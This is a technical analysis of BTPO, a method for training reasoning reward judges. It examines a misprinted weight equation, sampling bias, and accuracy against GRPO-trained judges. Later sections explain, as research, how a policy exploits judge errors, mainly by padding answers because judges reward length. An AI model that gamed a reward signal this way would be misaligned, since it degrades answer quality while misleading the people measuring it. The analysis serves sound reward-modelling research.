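For the preferred response, the judge becomes more likely to write thoughts like those that led to 0.4 and 0.3, and less likely to write ones like those that led to 0.2 and 0.1. For the rejected response, it becomes more likely to write thoughts like the most critical one (0.5) and less likely to write ones like the most generous (0.7). It also raises its rating of the preferred response after each of the four thoughts about it, and lowers its rating of the rejected response after each of the four about that one.

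The judge would learn nothing from this pair if the reward were only 0 or 1. Every thought about the rejected response led to a higher score than every thought about the preferred one, so all 16 pairings put the responses in the wrong order and would earn 0, making this a silent group. The graded scores still show that some thoughts were less wrong than others.

Graded scores also keep the judge training on a pair after it ranks the two responses correctly. If every thought gave the preferred response 0.6 and the rejected response 0.3, a 0/1 reward would be 1 every time and training on that pair would stop. Under the Bradley-Terry objective, q is 0.67, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.33 and the judge keeps widening the gap between the two scores.

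### The misprinted numerator

According to the derivation, the sample estimate of the misalignment weight should have the rejected response's "Yes" probabilities in the numerator, which gives 2.4/3.4, or 0.71, in the example. Equation 9 in both versions has the preferred response's probabilities there instead, which gives 1.0/3.4, or 0.29. The printed equation therefore estimates q, although its left-hand side is the probability that the rejected response wins.

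The difference would reverse the method's effect. Training a judge with the printed formula would put a weight of 0.02 on a pair at q = 0.02 and 0.98 on a pair at q = 0.98, whereas GRPO treats the two extremes alike. Training would maximise −log(1 − q), which grows without limit as q approaches 1, so the pairs that the judge already fitted best would get the most weight.

A misprint is the more likely explanation. The equation just before it has the correct fraction, and the text describes a weight that is large when the judge gives the human preference a low probability. A few lines later, the October version also has the probability of the thought in place of the probability of "Yes", a slip that the next line corrects. But neither version states which form the training code used. Feng's *BTPO*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains trained judges and data but lists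 no training code. Until someone checks the code, it is somewhat uncertain whether the experiments tested the weight from the theory.

### What the "Yes" probability does to the weight

Even with the correct numerator, the judge still behaves differently from a scalar judge with the same q. Its score is the log of a probability, so it can't rise above 0, while a scalar judge's score can take any value.

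This limits how confident the judge can be about two good answers. If both responses have a "Yes" probability above 0.5, q can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, even when the judge ranks them correctly. To reach q = 0.98, the judge has to lower the rejected response's "Yes" probability to about 0.02 or less. Many rejected responses are decent answers that lost to slightly better ones, and the objective keeps training the judge to answer "No" to them. After training, a low score may therefore mean that a response resembles ones that lost comparisons rather than that it is bad.

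The training signal is also weak when the judge gives both responses a high probability of "Yes". Let u be the logit of "Yes", the adjustable number behind the probability, so that s = σ(u). Then ∇ log s = (1 − s)∇u, and the factor 1 − s almost vanishes as s approaches 1. Suppose that every thought leads to a "Yes" probability of 0.98 for both responses. Because the probabilities are equal, q is 0.5 and the misalignment weight is also 0.5, but the push on each "Yes" logit is only 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01. If both probabilities were 0.02, q would still be 0.5 but the push would be 0.49. In the October version, the thoughts also get little signal when both probabilities are high, because nearly equal "Yes" probabilities produce nearly equal weights.

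The misalignment weight therefore corrects the under-training caused by the objective, but not the under-training caused by this way of scoring. A judge that initially answers "Yes" to almost everything could learn slowly from pairs that a scalar judge with the same q would learn from quickly. A simple remedy would be to ask a stricter question, so that the starting probabilities of "Yes" are lower.

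### Bias with only four thoughts

Feng and colleagues describe their estimates of both weights as consistent, meaning they approach the true values as the number of thoughts grows. The estimates are still biased for any fixed number of thoughts, because each is a ratio of two sampled quantities, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

A hypothetical example shows roughly how large the bias is. Suppose one thought in ten identifies what is good about the preferred response and leads to a "Yes" probability of 0.9, while the other nine lead to 0.1. The true average is 0.18. If the rejected response always gets 0.3, the true misalignment weight is 0.3/0.48, or 0.625. Estimates from four thoughts average 0.657, which is close, but individual estimates are less reliable. In 66% of groups, none of the four thoughts identifies what is good about the preferred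 response, and the estimate is 0.75.

The push towards better thoughts loses much more of its strength. Let ρ be the probability that the judge writes a perceptive thought. The true gradient of log p₊ through the choice of thoughts is (0.9 − 0.1)∇ρ/0.18, or 4.4∇ρ. The four-thought estimate averages 1.8∇ρ, about 40% of the true size, and the sixteen-thought estimate averages 3.6∇ρ. The direction is right in this case, but with four thoughts the judge learns to write the rare good thought at less than half the intended rate. A higher learning rate wouldn't fully correct this, because the shortfall depends on how unevenly the scores are spread. When the "Yes" probabilities within a group are close together, the four-thought estimate is only about a quarter too small.

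The same cause limits MaxRL, the method from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. If every "Yes" probability were 0 or 1, each successful thought would have a self-normalised weight of 1 divided by the number of successes, which is the weight in Zheng's formulation of the basic MaxRL estimator. With four thoughts, that estimator covers only the first four terms of the likelihood series, so for a response with p = 0.02 it multiplies ∇p by 3.9 instead of 50.

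The pair weight mostly avoids this problem. It depends on two averages that four graded scores can estimate fairly well, and it never exceeds 1, whereas the factor 1/p grows without limit as p shrinks. So with four thoughts, the method is better at finding under-trained pairs than the rare thoughts that would correct them.

### The thought update in October and in March

In ordinary GRPO, the reward comes from an outside check, such as whether a verdict matches a label. Here, the reward for a thought comes from the probability the judge itself assigns to "Yes", and the label determines only whether that probability should be high or low. So the reward for the same thought changes as the judge learns.

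The October version deals with this by updating the ratings and the thoughts in turn. It first samples the thoughts, computes both weights and updates only the ratings. It then recomputes the weights with the updated judge and trains the thoughts on the new values. GRPO's limit on step size still applies, and it is measured against the model that wrote the thoughts, before its ratings were updated. Feng and colleagues drop the penalty for drifting from a reference model because they need the model only as a judge and omitting the penalty saves memory.

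For the thoughts, the October version subtracts 1/n from the self-normalised weight and multiplies the result by the misalignment weight. This follows the derivation, apart from the limit on step size and the scaling for length. The March version instead uses the self-normalised weights as rewards in GRPO's formula, which standardises them within each group.

Standardising cancels the self-normalisation, because dividing every "Yes" probability in a group by the same sum shrinks the differences between thoughts and their standard deviation by the same factor. The standardised rewards are therefore identical to those from the raw "Yes" probabilities. In the four-thought example, the preferred response's thoughts get −0.45, +1.34, −1.34 and +0.45. The rejected response's thoughts get 0, −1.41, +1.41 and 0 after reversing the sign.

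In October's version, before the misalignment weight is applied, the largest push on a thought about the preferred response was 0.15 and the largest on a thought about the rejected one was 0.04. In March's version the two are nearly equal, although the "Yes" probabilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 in one group and only from 0.5 to 0.7 in the other. Standardising helps when the judge gives both responses high "Yes" probabilities, because small differences between thoughts still produce a usable signal, but it also magnifies noise. "Yes" probabilities of 0.600, 0.601, 0.599 and 0.600 would get the same standardised rewards as 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, while under the October rule the pushes would be a hundred times smaller. The March update to the thoughts is therefore further from the likelihood gradient that motivates the method.

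## Do judges trained with the weight predict preferences better?

Feng and colleagues measured the static accuracy of BTPO judges on three datasets:

- Helpfulness and harmlessness has 20,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs from a public Anthropic collection of human preferences.
- Instruction following has 14,407 training pairs and 784 test pairs. Each pair holds two responses by Meta's Llama 4 to a complex request, and human experts marked which one followed the instructions better.
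- Maths has 16,252 training pairs and 841 test pairs of worked solutions by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The test problems come from GSM8K and another benchmark, MATH-500.

The experiments used four open models: Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared BTPO with four other ways of turning the same model into a judge. Plain Bradley-Terry training gives a scalar judge, and GRAM is a pairwise judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. The other two are reasoning judges trained with GRPO and a reward of 0 or 1. One is pairwise, and the other is pointwise and writes a score from 0 to 10.

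At test time each reasoning judge wrote one thought, always choosing the most probable next word, with no majority vote. Pairwise judges saw every test pair in both orders, and their accuracy is averaged over the two orders. The table gives the October version's results, in per cent, for the two larger models.

| Base model | Training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
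|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | BTPO | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 |
| | Plain Bradley-Terry | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| | GRAM | 68.7 | 50.2 | 81.0 |
| | Pairwise GRPO | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| | Pointwise GRPO | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| | Plain Bradley-Terry | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| | GRAM | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| | Pairwise GRPO | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| | Pointwise GRPO | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |

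BTPO came first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over plain Bradley-Terry averaged 2.5 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.9 on instruction following and 5.1 on maths. The largest lead was 9.1 points, on maths with the smaller Qwen model.

Many of the individual leads could be luck. If two judges disagree on a fifth of 1,000 test pairs, chance can easily produce a difference of up to 2.8 points, and none of the four leads on instruction following is larger than that. Feng and colleagues give one figure per judge, without error bars. Still, luck alone is unlikely to produce 12 leads out of 12, even though the four models share each test set.

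Both methods in the comparison with plain Bradley-Terry use the misalignment weight, so the comparison tests whether reasoning helps a judge that already has the weight. It provides little evidence about the weight's effect. That evidence has to come from the comparison with GRPO and from an experiment that removes the weight.

### GRPO judges at the level of chance

Pairwise GRPO did worse than plain Bradley-Terry in every comparison. It trailed by 2.1 to 6.1 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on the other two datasets it scored between 50.0% and 53.7%, hardly better than chance.

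Neglecting under-trained pairs doesn't explain scores this low well. A judge that can't tell two responses apart has a q of about 0.5, where GRPO trains on the pair as strongly as likelihood does, so it should at least start to learn. The maths scores are especially odd. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 7B solves 73.3% of MATH-500 on average. A judge that solved each problem and picked the response with the matching answer would do far better than 53.7%.

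Feng and colleagues raised any accuracy below 50% to 50%, which hides some of what went wrong. They say scores below 50% typically come from formatting errors. Eight of the 24 GRPO results are exactly 50.0%. A pairwise judge that always picks the response in the same position would also average 50% over the two orders. In either case, the figure doesn't measure how well the judge can tell a good response from a bad one.

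Pointwise judges are further handicapped because they can give both responses the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues found that untrained Llama 3.1 8B, scoring responses one at a time, tied on 25.1% of pairs in a benchmark of checkable questions and ranked 42.9% correctly. It was right on 57% of the pairs where its scores differed. If ties count as errors, as they do in the pointwise training reward, such a judge would score 42.9%, and Feng and colleagues would record 50%. A BTPO judge almost never ties, because its score is a probability with many decimal places.

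The pairwise format itself may explain the poor results on instruction following. GRAM also scored between 50.0% and 53.3% there, although it writes no thoughts and doesn't use GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluating two responses together is harder for models, partly because such inputs are rarer in pretraining. GRAM reached 71.9% to 81.0% on maths, so the format can't explain GRPO's failure there.

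The fairest comparison is on helpfulness and harmlessness, where no score fell to the 50% floor and every pairwise GRPO judge exceeded 60%. BTPO led pairwise GRPO by 5.7 to 7.5 points, which is too large to be chance but much smaller than its leads of more than 30 points on maths. Even this smaller lead can't be attributed to the weight alone, because BTPO also reads one response at a time, learns from graded scores and has no output format to learn.

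### The reply with RM-R1

None of the judges had a supervised warm-up, in which a model first imitates good examples of the task. Feng and colleagues left it out because the judges' output formats differ too much for a fair comparison. The omission probably hurts GRPO more than BTPO, because a GRPO judge gets no reward for a correct opinion in the wrong format.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the lack of a warm-up explained the result by testing a published judge that had one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, first trained models to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, and then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The version based on Qwen2.5 7B scored 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction following and 55.0% on maths. Further training on Feng and colleagues' own data raised the maths score to 55.9% and left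 the other two unchanged. Feng and colleagues conclude that earlier reasoning judges fail because they neglect preference modelling, and that a warm-up doesn't fix this.

The same judge scores much higher on other tests. Chen and colleagues report 85.2% on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on questions from the MATH dataset, the source of MATH-500, and found that it misjudged 16.9% of the questions it could solve. A judge with these results should not score 55% on a test built from MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K, unless the pairs are unusually hard or something in the set-up interferes.

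The prompt is one possible cause. RM-R1 was trained with detailed instructions to classify the task, then either solve the problem or write a weighted list of criteria. Feng and colleagues' template for pairwise judges leaves out such instructions, and they don't say whether they gave RM-R1 its own prompt instead. The extra training probably didn't change the judge much, since two of the three scores stayed the same to the first decimal place.

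The table for this comparison also contains an error. It lists BTPO on Qwen2.5 7B at 61.4% for instruction following and 85.4% for maths, but the appendix gives 60.1% and 87.6%. In the appendix, 61.4% belongs to Llama 3.2 3B and 85.4% to Qwen2.5 3B, so someone probably copied from the wrong rows. The error doesn't affect the ranking. The paper also gives the size of the instruction-following test set as 784 pairs in one place and 704 where the appendix splits it by type of conversation. All of BTPO's figures here come from its inventors.

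### Accurate judges trained on outcome rewards

Three other teams improved reasoning judges by rewarding correct verdicts, the kind of training that failed in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Two of them used the same base models. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training for judges without a supervised warm-up. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small errors and avoid favouring answers for their attractive style. PPE has one part with checkable answers and one with human votes from a public chatbot-comparison site.

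| Judge | Base model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 |
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B | RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 |
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B | PPE, checkable answers | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B | PPE, human votes | 56.4 | 60.3 |
| S2J, verdict reward only | Qwen2.5 7B | PPE, checkable answers | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| S2J, verdict reward only | Qwen2.5 7B | PPE, human votes | 60.4 | 62.7 |
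| RM-R1, GRPO only | Qwen2.5 32B | RewardBench | 85.8 | 89.5 |

J1 is the most direct counterexample, because it used GRPO on a model that Feng and colleagues also used. Its accuracy on the mathematics questions in PPE rose from 62.9% to 70.0%, whereas their pairwise GRPO judge, trained on mathematics pairs from the same starting model, scored 50.2% on their own test. Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of J1 to keep by its RewardBench score, which slightly inflates that row. They found that rewarding correct formatting made no noticeable difference. J1 didn't depend on majority voting either, since a vote over 32 verdicts raised its overall PPE accuracy only from 59.8% to 61.3%.

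The S2J results suggest that judges also make errors by failing to use what they know. Sun and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5 7B misjudged 37.3% of the questions it could solve when asked directly. Rewarding only the verdict reduced this to 30.4%. Having the judge solve the problem before comparing the responses, and giving it half the reward for a good solution, reduced it to 21.1% and raised accuracy on PPE's checkable questions to 65.5%. Many of the errors that remained under a verdict reward were therefore of this kind. Sun and colleagues trained with DAPO, the GRPO variant that replaces silent groups, so their result also doesn't show what plain GRPO would have done.

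Some evidence in these papers favours Feng and colleagues. The gains on human votes are small, only 0.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of J1. Whitehouse and colleagues also quote results for two 27-billion-parameter judges from DeepSeek, each trained on 237,000 preference pairs. The scalar Bradley-Terry judge scored 67.5% on PPE overall. The generative judge scored 62.2%, or 65.2% with voting over 32 samples, even though its training included reinforcement learning and a large supervised stage.

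Larger judges also predict preferences better. Averaged over the benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, Chen and colleagues' reasoning judges based on Qwen2.5 scored 73.9% with 7 billion parameters, 77.8% with 14 billion and 81.2% with 32 billion. A scalar judge based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.5%, higher than the smallest of these but lower than the other two. Feng and colleagues used only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the sizes at which reasoning judges are weakest. Their claim that earlier methods need very capable base models is consistent with this pattern.

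At 32 billion parameters, the ranking of likelihood and GRPO reverses. Chen and colleagues trained one version of the model to output the correct verdict without reasoning, which amounts to likelihood training. That version averaged 77.4% on the three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for the version trained with a warm-up and GRPO. Adding the warm-up before direct verdict training raised the average only to 77.8%. The GRPO judge also reasoned at test time, so the comparison can't establish that its pair weights are better, only that they don't prevent a large reasoning judge from beating a likelihood-trained one.

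Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Chen and colleagues measured their 7-billion-parameter judge at 66.4% on RMB, and Sun and colleagues measured the same judge at 72.9%, partly on random samples of the benchmark. A difference of a few points between two papers may come only from how each team ran the test.

### Removing the weight

Feng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B with BTPO without the misalignment weight. Only this experiment changes the weight and keeps the rest of the method, so it tests their claim most directly. They also tried a scalar judge that read thoughts the untrained model had written in advance.

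| Training, Llama 3.2 3B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| BTPO without the weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Bradley-Terry with prewritten thoughts | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| Pairwise GRPO | 63.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |

Without the weight, accuracy fell by 11.4 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 2.9 on instruction following and 19.5 on maths. In each case accuracy was then lower than with plain Bradley-Terry, though only by 0.2 points on instruction following. A reasoning judge of this design needs the weight or something with the same effect.

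But the experiment doesn't recreate the objectives that Feng and colleagues criticise. Deleting 1 − q from the gradient leaves ∇(log p₊ − log p₋), the gradient of the judge's log-odds, so every pair gets a weight of 1. At q = 0.02 this is almost the same as BTPO's 0.98, so the altered method doesn't ignore under-trained pairs. It differs at q = 0.98, where it weights a pair 50 times as heavily as BTPO and expected accuracy do, and at least seven times as heavily as GRPO does.

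The altered objective also has no upper limit, because the log of the preferred response's "Yes" probability can't rise above 0 but the log of the rejected response's can fall forever. Suppose the judge correctly ranks a pair, giving the preferred response 0.9 and the rejected one 0.001. Then q is 0.999, and BTPO's push on the rejected response's "Yes" logit is about 0.001. Without the weight, the push is still 0.999, about 900 times as large. Training therefore keeps lowering a probability that is already tiny, and since all pairs share the judge's parameters, this can damage its verdicts on other pairs. Expected accuracy and GRPO don't have this problem, because their pushes shrink as q approaches 1.

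The drop could therefore come from instability that GRPO doesn't share. The drop still supports part of the argument, because language models usually train with an optimiser that rescales gradients, so the relative weights of pairs matter more than their absolute size. BTPO gives much more weight to under-trained pairs than to well-trained ones, while the altered method weights both equally. A closer test would be to multiply the misalignment weight by q, which would turn the same judge's objective into expected accuracy.

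The table also shows that the weight isn't the only reason BTPO beats GRPO. On instruction following, BTPO led pairwise GRPO by 11.3 points, and 8.4 of those points remained without the weight. On maths, 12.1 of the 31.6 points remained. The remaining leads most likely come from reading one response at a time, using graded scores and having no format to get wrong. On helpfulness and harmlessness, however, BTPO without the weight scored 4.1 points below GRPO.

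Prewritten thoughts changed the scalar judge's accuracy by less than a point on each dataset, while BTPO beat that judge by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Feng and colleagues infer that BTPO learns to write more informative thoughts. That is plausible, but the two judges also score responses differently, which could explain the gap. A "Yes"-probability judge trained without thoughts would help separate the two explanations.

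None of these results measures overfitting. To show that a judge overfits well-trained pairs and ignores the others, researchers would have to track q on individual training pairs, or at least compare accuracy on training and test pairs. Feng and colleagues report only test accuracy and infer that this happens. When Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with GRPO and no warm-up, its reward dropped sharply near the end of training, and they suggest overfitting as a possible cause. But an overfitted judge would normally keep earning reward on its training pairs, so a general breakdown of training fits the drop better.

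### Unbalanced labels and unanimous verdicts

A judge trained on outcome rewards can also fail by learning which verdict is more common. Xiong and colleagues trained judges to label single steps in mathematical solutions as good or bad. To make the labels, they had the solver complete each solution many times from just before and just after the step, and checked whether the step lowered its success rate. With GRPO and a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label, a judge can do well by mostly answering "good" if good steps are more common. The team therefore discarded examples until the two labels were equally frequent.

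Even a small imbalance did harm. In one dataset 56.5% of steps were good, and training a 7-billion-parameter judge without balancing lowered its score from 60.5 to 47.9 on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution. On the GSM8K part, the judge's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 42.5% on solutions with an error and rose from 80.0% to 95.5% on error-free solutions.

Here too the judge gets one group of examples right at the expense of another, but the cause is that one label is more common. If a judge can't tell the steps apart, training with likelihood would teach it to match the 56.5% split, as it would with annotators who disagree, instead of always giving the more common answer. The simplest remedy is to balance the data without changing the objective. For a pairwise judge, the equivalent is to show each pair in both orders. When Whitehouse and colleagues did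 this instead of picking one order at random, J1 judged 42.0% of pairs on the difficult JudgeBench test correctly in both orders, up from 36.6%. Their stricter reward for being right in both orders raised this to 45.4%.

Xiong and colleagues also observed silent groups in a real judge. They sampled four verdicts per step, and early in their experiments all four often came to agree. The gradient then vanished, and training stopped making progress after about 200 steps. They reduced the problem by raising GRPO's upper limit on step size, which let rare outputs gain probability faster.

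Xiong and colleagues also compared training objectives for judges that give no reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge trained by GRPO to give only a verdict scored 34.3 on ProcessBench, against 24.1 for a classifier trained by likelihood on the same kind of labels. The argument about pair weights would suggest the opposite result. However, Xiong and colleagues describe balancing the labels only for reinforcement learning, so the data may account for some of GRPO's lead.

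## How could neglected pairs become errors that a policy exploits?

Feng and colleagues don't train a policy against their judges, so they don't test whether neglected pairs lead to over-optimisation. For that to happen, the neglected pairs must have something in common, so that ignoring them leaves the judge with a wrong general rule. The policy must also be able to write answers that score highly under that rule. A small constructed example shows how both conditions can hold.

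### A judge that rewards length

Suppose a judge scores each response as a × length + b × correctness. Length is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and correctness is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The judge trains on 100 preference pairs. In 90, the two responses are equally correct and the annotator preferred the long one. In the other 10, the annotator preferred a short, correct response to a long, wrong one.

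Partway through training, the judge has learned only the common pattern, with a = 3 and b = 0. On a common pair, the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other (a = 3), so q is 0.95. On a rare pair, it scores 3 points lower (b − a = −3), so q is 0.05.

Each common pair pushes a up, while each rare pair pushes a down and b up. With the pair weights for a one-logit judge, the gradients summed over all 100 pairs are:

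| Objective | Push on a (length) | Push on b (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | +3.6 | +0.45 |
| GRPO (large groups) | +17 | +2.1 |
| Likelihood | −5.3 | +9.5 |

Expected accuracy and GRPO give each rare pair the same weight as a common one, so the 90 common pairs have more influence than the 10 rare ones. Both objectives keep raising the rewards for length and correctness, but the reward for length rises faster, so plain gradient steps make the judge even worse on the rare pairs. Likelihood gives each rare pair 20 times the weight of a common one, so it lowers the reward for length and raises the reward for correctness.

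Suppose a policy starts training against the judge at this point. On some questions it writes a short correct answer 90% of the time and a long wrong one 10% of the time. The judge scores the short answer 0 and the long one 3. Under a KL penalty with τ = 1, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score) and rescales. The long answer's probability is multiplied by about 20 before rescaling, and its share rises from 10% to 69%. The average judge score rises from 0.3 to 2.1, while the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 31%. Static accuracy would barely reveal this problem, since the judge ranks 90% of pairs correctly on any test set with the same mix.

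The harm depends on what the policy can write. The judge also gives a score of 3 to a long correct answer, so a policy that could write long correct answers just as easily would become wordier but no less accurate.

Real judges learn to reward length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and score in a standard scalar judge, although the training data contained no explicit preference for length. The judge learned this shortcut even though its Bradley-Terry loss applied the misalignment weight to every pair.

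Policies exploit the shortcut too. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO doubled its average response length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that scales down the reward of long responses gave comparable or better quality at 1,178 tokens, so the extra length was mostly padding. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the generative judges used to train that reasoning model preferred longer outputs to concise ones that might have been better. Checking and correcting the judges before training often failed to prevent this, so the team monitored length during training and recalibrated the judges when the policy began to exploit the bias. None of these reports traces the bias to neglected pairs.

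### A delay or a permanent error

The judge in the example ranks all 100 pairs correctly whenever a is positive and b is larger than a. Davis and Recht's argument then applies, and the objectives may differ only in how soon they correct the rare pairs.

The delay can still be very long. If training follows the gradient in tiny steps, maximising likelihood soon brings q on the rare pairs to 0.5. Maximising expected accuracy first lowers q on them from 0.05 to about 0.001. By the time q begins to rise, training has run more than 200 times as long as it took to reach 0.5 with likelihood at the same learning rate. A reasoning judge that samples eight verdicts would be worse off, because at q = 0.001 more than 99% of its groups on those pairs would give no training signal.

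But the length of the delay depends on the optimiser. The widely used Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so a small gradient on b can still produce a normal-sized step. If a and b moved at exactly the same speed, training on expected accuracy would leave the rare pairs at 0.05 until a reached about 5.3, then correct them quickly. A real judge has no single parameter for correctness, so Adam would probably help it less.

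Research on ordinary classifiers also suggests that the effect of example weights fades as training continues. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested fixed weights that favoured one class over another by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough passes over the data, most weighted classifiers were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading on a standard set of small photographs.

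*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains that when a model can separate its training examples perfectly, training leads to the boundary with the widest margin whatever the examples' weights are. The weights change only the speed. The paper conjectures that this also holds for weights learned by a second model during training, because those weights settle to a constant. The likelihood objective's factor of 1/q on ∇q behaves similarly, since it approaches 1 on every pair as the judge fits them all.

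Judges usually stop training well before that point. Feng and colleagues trained theirs for two passes over the data, which is probably early enough for the weights to matter. Preference data also contains disagreements that no consistent judge can satisfy. The objectives can differ permanently on these, as they do when annotators split 70 to 30.

### Answers that no pair covers

Suppose the judge in the example trains until a = 3 and b = 6, so that q is 0.95 on every pair. It now ranks a short correct answer, which scores 6, above a long wrong one, which scores 3. But a wrong answer with length 3, three times as long as any response in the training data, scores 9, so the policy can still raise its score by writing very long wrong answers. Changing the pair weights cannot correct this, because no training pair contains such an answer.

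An under-trained pair is already in the dataset, so a better objective can make the judge learn from it. Other answers are uncovered, meaning that the training pairs provide little information about them, and correcting the judge's scores for these answers requires new labels or lucky generalisation. Training a policy tends to make uncovered answers the larger problem, because the policy's answers become less like those that annotators compared.

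Gao and colleagues make the same point with answer length. A judge may learn that longer answers are better because this was always true in its training data, and then apply the rule to lengths at which it no longer holds. Gao and colleagues expected failures of this kind to be the main reason the gold score fell in their experiments. Under their assumptions, independent random errors in the judge's scores would make the gold score rise more slowly but never fall.

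Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that a likelihood-trained judge whose score is a weighted sum of known features can learn its training comparisons well and still produce a bad policy. They showed that Bradley-Terry training recovers the true weights with an error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, but they measured that error only along the differences between responses that the data compares. They also constructed a case with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the response the judge scores highest falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for every n above 1.

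Suppose annotators compare three responses thousands of times but compare a fourth only once, against the best of the three. The fourth is truly worse by one point, but under the Bradley-Terry model it still has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, training raises its score as far as the model allows, and the policy always chooses it. The expected loss is at least 0.27 points, and thousands more comparisons among the other three wouldn't reduce it. The judge's average error over its training pairs would still be tiny. Giving badly fitted pairs extra weight can't help, because it only makes the judge learn the unlucky label faster.

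Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic approach, which chooses the policy that maximises the lowest average score consistent with the data. This penalises responses that the comparisons cover poorly. If the data covers the best policy's responses well enough, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They see the usual penalty for distance from the starting model as a rough substitute for this approach.

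Developers can also collect the missing comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest labelling pairs that differ in ways past data covers poorly. In their survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe the common alternative of labelling the pairs on which the judge is least confident. The misalignment weight can't guide this choice because it depends on a label these pairs don't have yet.

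Labelling the policy's own answers during training deals with the shift most directly. Using their formula for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimated that retraining the judge on fresh labels in k equal stages would raise the final gold score by βd log k, where d is the total distance the policy moves and β measures how strongly the gold score curves downward as the policy moves. Four stages instead of one would add about 1.4βd. The estimate assumes that the formula's coefficients stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

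### Small average error and large loss

Even a judge that is accurate on the starting policy's usual answers can mislead a search for the best one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured a judge by its mean squared error, ε², on answers drawn from the starting policy. They compared the chosen answer with those of a better policy and defined a coverage number C, which is large when the better policy's answers are rare under the starting policy. Whatever method picks the answer, they proved, there are cases where the loss is at least

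¼ √(C × ε²).

If the better policy always gives one answer that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 tries, C is 10,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge with a typical error ε of only 0.01 can then cause a loss of 0.25.

Best-of-n sampling adds another problem, because drawing more answers makes it more likely that one of them is badly overrated. A judge that is exactly right on 99% of answers and overrates the other 1% by 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.0001. With 100 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer is overrated, and the extra 0.1 may be enough for the judge to choose it. A judge with the same mean squared error could instead overrate one answer in 10,000 by a full point, and 10,000 draws would have the same 63% chance of including such an answer. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can grow roughly as √(n × ε²) for this reason, where ε² is the judge's mean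 squared error. When they used an open judge to choose among answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n increased.

If the training pairs come from the starting policy, using pair weights to correct under-trained pairs should lower ε, and the guaranteed minimum loss shrinks in proportion. But the weights don't change C, which depends on the policies and not on the judge. Improving static accuracy may not lower ε much, because accuracy measures only whether two responses are in the right order, while ε depends on how far each score is from the truth.

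### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A judge can also fail by giving a policy too little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, the variance of a judge's scores over the answers a policy currently writes to a prompt. If the judge gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, the gradient almost vanishes, even if the judge ranks every answer correctly.

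They proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, they also proved that the policy can improve arbitrarily slowly under a perfectly accurate judge, yet quickly under a judge that gets almost every pair wrong, if that second judge scores one good answer far above all the others. Because variance also depends on the policy, a judge that works better than another for one policy can work worse for a different policy.

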